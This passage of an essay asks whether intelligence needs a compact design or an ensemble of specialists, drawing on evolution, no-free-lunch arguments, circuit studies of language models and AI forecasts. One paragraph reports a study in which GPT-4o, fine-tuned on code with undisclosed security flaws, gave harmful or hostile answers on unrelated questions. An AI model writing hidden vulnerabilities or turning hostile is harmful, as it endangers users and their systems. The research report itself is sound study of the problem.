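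Other clever animals are a partial check, because a planet with observers must have at least one intelligent species but need not have clever crows as well. But Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal's way of solving problems may not scale up. Chess programs beat every human player, yet their methods are hard to adapt to other tasks. If crows and octopuses are ensembles, then ensembles can produce clever animals, but this is much weaker evidence about which designs can reach human-level intelligence.

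### Selection for survival at a low cost

DragonGod argues that if compact designs were possible, they would be more efficient than ensembles, so most general intelligences should be compact. But a compact design could be less fit if it used more energy or matured more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom add that in a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its extra ability to learn.

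The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to Bostrom and colleagues. A newborn's brain uses about 60 per cent, so a brain that needed much more energy would have been hard to feed.

The human brain can be good evidence against compact designs that an animal could support without being evidence against those it could not support. Suppose q is 0.9 for the first kind and zero for the second, and there is an even chance that any attainable design is of the first kind. Overall q is then 0.45, and a prior probability of 50 per cent falls to 35 per cent, rather than to the 9 per cent that a q of 0.9 would give.

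Selection also did not favour the ability to solve problems that animals never met. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and asked how a newly created human brain would cope in an octopus's body. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky grants that the motor cortex, which controls movement, might never adapt to eight arms. But human brains have always come in human bodies. He expects that if our ancestors had sometimes been born into randomly chosen bodies, we would have a motor cortex that could learn to control an octopus's body.

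His point applies to other specialised parts of the brain. A mechanism may be narrow because a broader one would not work, or because the ancestral environment never rewarded anything broader. Yudkowsky adds that natural selection never gave animals wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads there easily, but that engineers still make vehicles and skyscrapers.

### Birds and aeroplanes

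The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), a response to people who argue that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that the human brain would look exactly as it does now even if a simple neural network could match human abilities by being ten times the size of a brain and training for ten times as long.

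One of his reasons is that a large brain is a burden. If the brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, a brain that used ten times as much would raise a person's total needs to 2.8 times the current level. Such a brain would also be hard to carry and even harder to give birth to. Specialised parts that achieved the same results in a smaller brain would therefore be well worth having.

Long training is a disadvantage too. An animal that needs a childhood ten times as long has many more chances to be eaten, so selection favours instincts. Kokotajlo also suggests that most of the brain's complexity may serve to direct its abilities towards reproduction and may contribute little to the abilities themselves.

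In terms of the calculation, he claims that q is close to zero for simple designs that need a lot of tissue and experience. His reasons support this well when a simple design does need that much of both, but they don't apply to a compact design that would fit in an ordinary skull and learn at an ordinary speed. A simple architecture is also not quite the same as a compact one, though a large network that learns everything by one rule is a natural candidate for both.

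He also gives a weaker reason, that evolution can find clever improvements with almost no extra trials because it tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. This is true of improvements it can reach by small, useful steps. But if the specialised parts worked only after several coordinated mutations, they would also be slow to evolve.

Kokotajlo compares the brain with a bird. Birds flap their wings, steer in ways that puzzled early engineers, and use far less energy than aeroplanes. Aeroplanes did without most of these features, though somebody in the 1890s could have listed them as reasons why powered flight was a long way off. Kokotajlo and an assistant collected data on the power and weight of old engines, and found that the first aeroplanes flew at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

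He calls this weak evidence about AI, because it is a single case and flight may not be typical. Flight does show that evolution can produce a complicated solution and never produce a simpler one that also works. The simpler one used engines and fuel that no bird could have had, so the case is most relevant to compact designs that need resources animals lack.

### No free lunch

DragonGod also makes an argument that doesn't rely on the human brain. It appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Three coin flips show why. Of the eight possible sequences, two begin with two heads. One of those ends in heads and the other in tails, so no rule for predicting the third flip can beat guessing on average. If the real world were like this, no single method could work on everything.

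DragonGod accepts that the real world has structure, and so treats how far the theorems apply as a matter of degree. The more structure a method can exploit, the more general the best single method should be. DragonGod then infers from the ensemble-like human brain that the world perhaps has too little structure for us to escape the theorems entirely. But the brain was already the evidence for the original argument, so the theorems add no independent support. If the brain is an ensemble for historical reasons, it is weak evidence of how much structure the world has.

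Chollet had used the same theorems to deny that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky's reply compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives heads a chance of five in six on the next flip. It starts by treating a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails as equally likely, then updates those odds after each flip.

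Laplace's rule loses very little accuracy by being general. One way to score a predictor is to add log₂(1/p) bits each time something happens that it gave a probability of p, so a lower total is better. Over 100 flips, a predictor that always gives heads a 50 per cent chance scores 100 bits. If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule scores about 102. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule scores about 87, and somebody who knew the bias from the start would score about 84.

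Other methods are even more general than Laplace's rule. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in the kind of world we live in. This answers Chollet, but it doesn't establish that the most general methods are compact, because the person might have noticed the pattern with one of a hundred separate pattern detectors.

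A commenter on DragonGod's essay questioned the link between structure and single methods. Two families of landscapes, in which the aim is to find the highest ground, illustrate the objection. In one, every landscape has the same broad, smooth hill, buried under many random bumps that vary between landscapes. The bumps limit how well any method can do, but the best method is simple, since it only has to estimate the shape of the hill and go to the top. The other family is a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. It offers far more to exploit, but a method has to find and deal with each spike separately. Finding one spike among a million possible places takes about 20 bits of information, and knowing where one is does not help to find the next, so finding all hundred takes about 2,000 bits.

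The commenter warned against taking this image too literally, and DragonGod declined to discuss it, having said that this was the least certain part of the essay. It is still a good counterexample, because it shows that many separate pieces of knowledge can be more useful than a single formula even in a world with plenty of structure.

However, a single process could produce many pieces of knowledge. It could find and remember spikes wherever they are, which would be most useful if the spikes kept moving. The commenter thought the real world had simple underlying principles that appeared differently in different places because of accidents of history. The best response to such a world might be a general way of learning specialised methods, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out a compact learner of that kind.

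## What do machines built by other means add?

A machine with a compact design would prove that such designs are possible, just as a compact brain would have. Engineers do not have to follow evolution's route, so the obstacles that may have kept animals from evolving a compact design would not necessarily stop engineers from building one.

### What engineers can do that evolution cannot

An engineer can discard an architecture and start again. In 2017 researchers at Google proposed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The researchers dropped the recurrent connections that most earlier language networks relied on, without having to keep a half-converted network competitive in the meantime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will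 create AGI* that engineers usually work like this when they imitate living things. To build machines with flapping wings, for example, they studied aerodynamics and tested prototypes rather than breeding generations of random designs.

Training a network by gradient descent also differs from natural selection. Mutations arise whether or not they will help, whereas gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight (connection strength) would raise or lower the network's error, then adjusts all the weights together. Calculating this for a billion weights takes only a few times as much work as running the network once, while testing each weight separately would take a billion runs.

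Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and should be 1. If both weights are 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, as with interdependent mutations on a plateau. The error, (1 − ab)², has a slope of −2b(1 − ab) with respect to a and −2a(1 − ab) with respect to b. If both weights start at 0.01 and each step moves them downhill by a tenth of the slope, they grow by about 20 per cent a step at first, and the product passes 0.9 after about 30 steps. Selection would have difficulty from the same starting point, because the first such increases would change the output by only a few parts in 100,000, and drift could easily outweigh such a small advantage.

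Gradient descent still depends on where it starts. If both weights start at exactly 0, both slopes are 0 and the network never learns, which is one reason engineers begin with small random weights. Gradient descent can also settle on a local optimum, though with billions of weights there are many directions that might lead out of it. The order of training matters too, as with the networks that drew the same skull but were organised very differently inside.

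Engineers inherit designs too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that today's dominant language models are only a local optimum, and that the field stays near it because everyone uses the same tools and benchmarks. It also objects that errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each word, a 1,000-word answer would be error-free only 37 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself. The point about shared tools is stronger. An unfinished architecture does not have to survive in the wild, but somebody has to fund it while an older one performs better.

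### A short program and a large network

Byrnes compares the genome to an AI system's source code, learning during a lifetime to training, and the adult mind to the trained network.

The code for a basic language model can be a few hundred lines long. It specifies one block of computation, repeats it dozens of times and includes nothing about grammar, chemistry or chess. The main learning process is also simple. The model predicts the next piece of text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Developers add further stages, such as training on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers, but these mostly adjust the same weights in the same way. In these two respects, a language model looks more compact than a human brain, which has several learning processes and many inherited drives.

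Some models contain many subnetworks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The code gives all the experts the same design, and training makes them differ. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* treats the use of experts as an admission that specialists work better, but the specialisation is in the trained network rather than the inherited design.

Language models learn from text by people who already had general intelligence, so they are not a clean test of whether a compact learner could have produced it by itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes attributes nearly all of their power to imitating this text. He contrasts them with the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language without a grammatical language to copy. The amount of text is also far beyond any animal's experience. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11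 trillion words. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need about a million years to take in that many.

### Do different tasks use different parts?

A compact learning process can produce a trained network of either kind. To find out which, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that a particular task depends on. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons that process the information at each position separately.

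Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five small models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed and kept the top tenth. They defined the task's circuit as the parts they kept for at least half of the examples. Then they switched off whole circuits and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples.

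When the parts were whole heads and blocks, the tasks shared most of them. The average overlap implies that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their parts. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With a second way of scoring the parts, the difference was 5.4 points.

Single neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Switching off a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task far more than switching off another task's neurons, and only closely related tasks shared many neurons. But the neurons that mattered varied greatly between examples of the same task. The task's circuit typically included about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for an example, compared with 89 per cent of the heads and blocks.

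The overlap between tasks in the heads and blocks they use is therefore weak evidence for a compact network. Each block in these models has between 8,000 and 10,000 neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any process within it. Scans of the brain's multiple-demand system have the same limitation. The measured overlap also depends on the scoring method. By the same calculation, the circuits that the two methods found for a single task shared only about 37 per cent of their parts, which is less than the overlap one method found between different tasks.

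Other results suggest that sharing depends on how similar the tasks are. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73 per cent of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Knowledge-retrieval tasks shared many heads with one another, while unrelated tasks often used separate ones. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for neurons, but warns that a shared head may respond to different facts in different tasks and affect later parts of the network differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming, in a new case, that tasks will or won't share circuits.

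### A workspace for many tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for general machinery in a trained model. Anthropic published this study of its own Claude models in July. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes run separately, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them. The researchers looked for something with a similar role in a language model, without claiming that the model had experiences.

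They first found, for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that on average made the model more likely to produce it later. Typically about 25 of these patterns were noticeably active at once, and together they accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

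If many processes use the same information, replacing that information once should change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the replacements were made twice as strong. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a way the method misses.

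Much of the model's work did not depend on the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest workspace patterns at each position and tested the model on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text, but its scores on translation, analogies and questions that needed several steps fell well below those of a smaller Claude model.

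The trained model therefore has some machinery that serves many tasks and much that works without this shared machinery, rather like the adult brain in the previous sections. This does not establish that the model is an ensemble in the strong sense of Cosmides and Tooby, because Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the remaining activity divides into separate modules. A pattern that many processes can use also may not solve many problems itself. It could be how an ensemble combines its parts.

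The finding still needs independent confirmation. Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. They say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the research was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

### Does training in one subject help in others?

Transfer between subjects is a more direct test of whether improvements are general. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared models trained on text alone with models that also learned from computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent relative to text alone, a much smaller gain than the roughly twelvefold improvement in programming.

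Transfer also depends on how a model is trained. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other subjects. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, in two ways. Learning by trial and reward often improved its performance in other subjects too, while learning by copying worked solutions often made it worse at them. The same network could look more or less compact depending on how it learned, so a failure to transfer does not prove that a network's abilities are separate.

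Narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects on behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. Something in the network evidently influences conduct across many subjects, but this doesn't show that the network has an ability shared across them.

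Abilities can remain very uneven even when they improve together. In July 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the length of tasks that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate in different subjects, measuring length by how long a task would take a person. The tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software or mathematics, but their length was growing at similar rates in most subjects. We would expect similar rates if a common process drove the improvement, but they could also occur if developers worked on every subject at once with growing budgets.

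### A simple core still to be found?

Byrnes thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and offers the human brain as proof that one exists. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and also cites the small genome and the short time since the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Someone can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, with no change to the brain's design.

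Byrnes also explains why a core like this would suit human designers. Automated training works best for programs that need little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as ones that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms need a lot of compute to run, but are based on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again. People should therefore design the learner and let it acquire the complicated knowledge. He argued that no automated search had yet designed a leading learning algorithm from scratch. The rule that DeepMind's search discovered in 2025 weakens this argument, though people designed much of the system around it.

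The brain proves that a learning system whose instructions fit in a genome is enough for human abilities, but not that the system is simple. A small genome can hold many specialised skills, and the evidence that the whole cortex learns by one rule is incomplete. Byrnes himself says nobody knows how the cortex works. The robot example shows that people can learn flexibly, but that flexibility could come from several learning processes working together instead of a single one.

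Byrnes argues that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time even if they look simple afterwards, as with wheels on suitcases. He is answering the common objection that, given the money at stake, somebody would have found a much better kind of AI by now if one existed. His argument allows for an undiscovered core but gives no reason to think one is likely.

### How general are people?

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, sees many of the skills that impress Byrnes as narrow. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an argument in December 2025 between LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because people cannot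 search through enough possible moves.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

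LeCun and his co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization* (February 2026) that a brain with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Their position is close to Chollet's, since he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills and they want to measure how quickly it adapts. But they object to his description of human intelligence as general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction.

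Much of this dispute is about what "general" should mean. Hassabis is discussing what an architecture could learn without practical limits, while LeCun is discussing what people can do within them. Neither argument shows whether the brain is compact. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory can run any program, including one made of a thousand specialists, so generality in Hassabis's sense doesn't require a compact design. People's weakness at chess doesn't rule out a compact design either, because a compact learner with slow neurons would also be bad at it.

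*AI Must Embrace Specialization* makes the more relevant claim that limited resources favour specialists. A system that divides its capacity between predicting protein structures and folding laundry should do worse at each than a system devoted to that task alone. This is plausible when the tasks have little in common. But when tasks share some structure, learning one can reduce what the system has to learn for the other, as the results on code suggest. The paper argues from general principles and does not measure how often conflict between tasks outweighs this benefit.

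### What this means for the pace of AI progress

Suppose an AI system has 100 skills, and improving any one of them takes a team ten weeks. If a single process produces all the skills, one team could improve everything in ten weeks. If the skills are separate, the same gains would take one team 1,000 weeks, and finishing in ten might require 100 teams. A compact design could therefore make progress much faster and let a small group overtake a large one.

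Byrnes expects something like this once researchers find his simple core. He guesses that an AI system could learn human-level abilities on a single gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the new method first looks impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years to build a system that surpasses people in nearly everything. He says a similar advance takes millions of person-years in the forecast *AI 2027*. His figures depend on the core being both simple and sufficient, which is the point in dispute.

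But progress need not be slow even if a trained mind is an ensemble of specialists. As the commenter on DragonGod's essay pointed out, a better way of making specialists improves all of them. DragonGod expected this to bring faster learning more than higher accuracy, but where examples are scarce the two go together. Suppose the error in each skill is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and a new method learns as much from 10,000 examples as the old one did from 20,000. With 10,000 examples per skill, the new method's error is 29 per cent lower than the old one's in every skill, even if no two skills share a circuit.

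The pace of progress therefore depends more on the learning process than on how the trained network is organised. Skills would still need separate work only where developers lack examples or a reliable way to check answers. AI systems might eventually do much of that work themselves, so even an ensemble could improve quickly without the 100 human teams.
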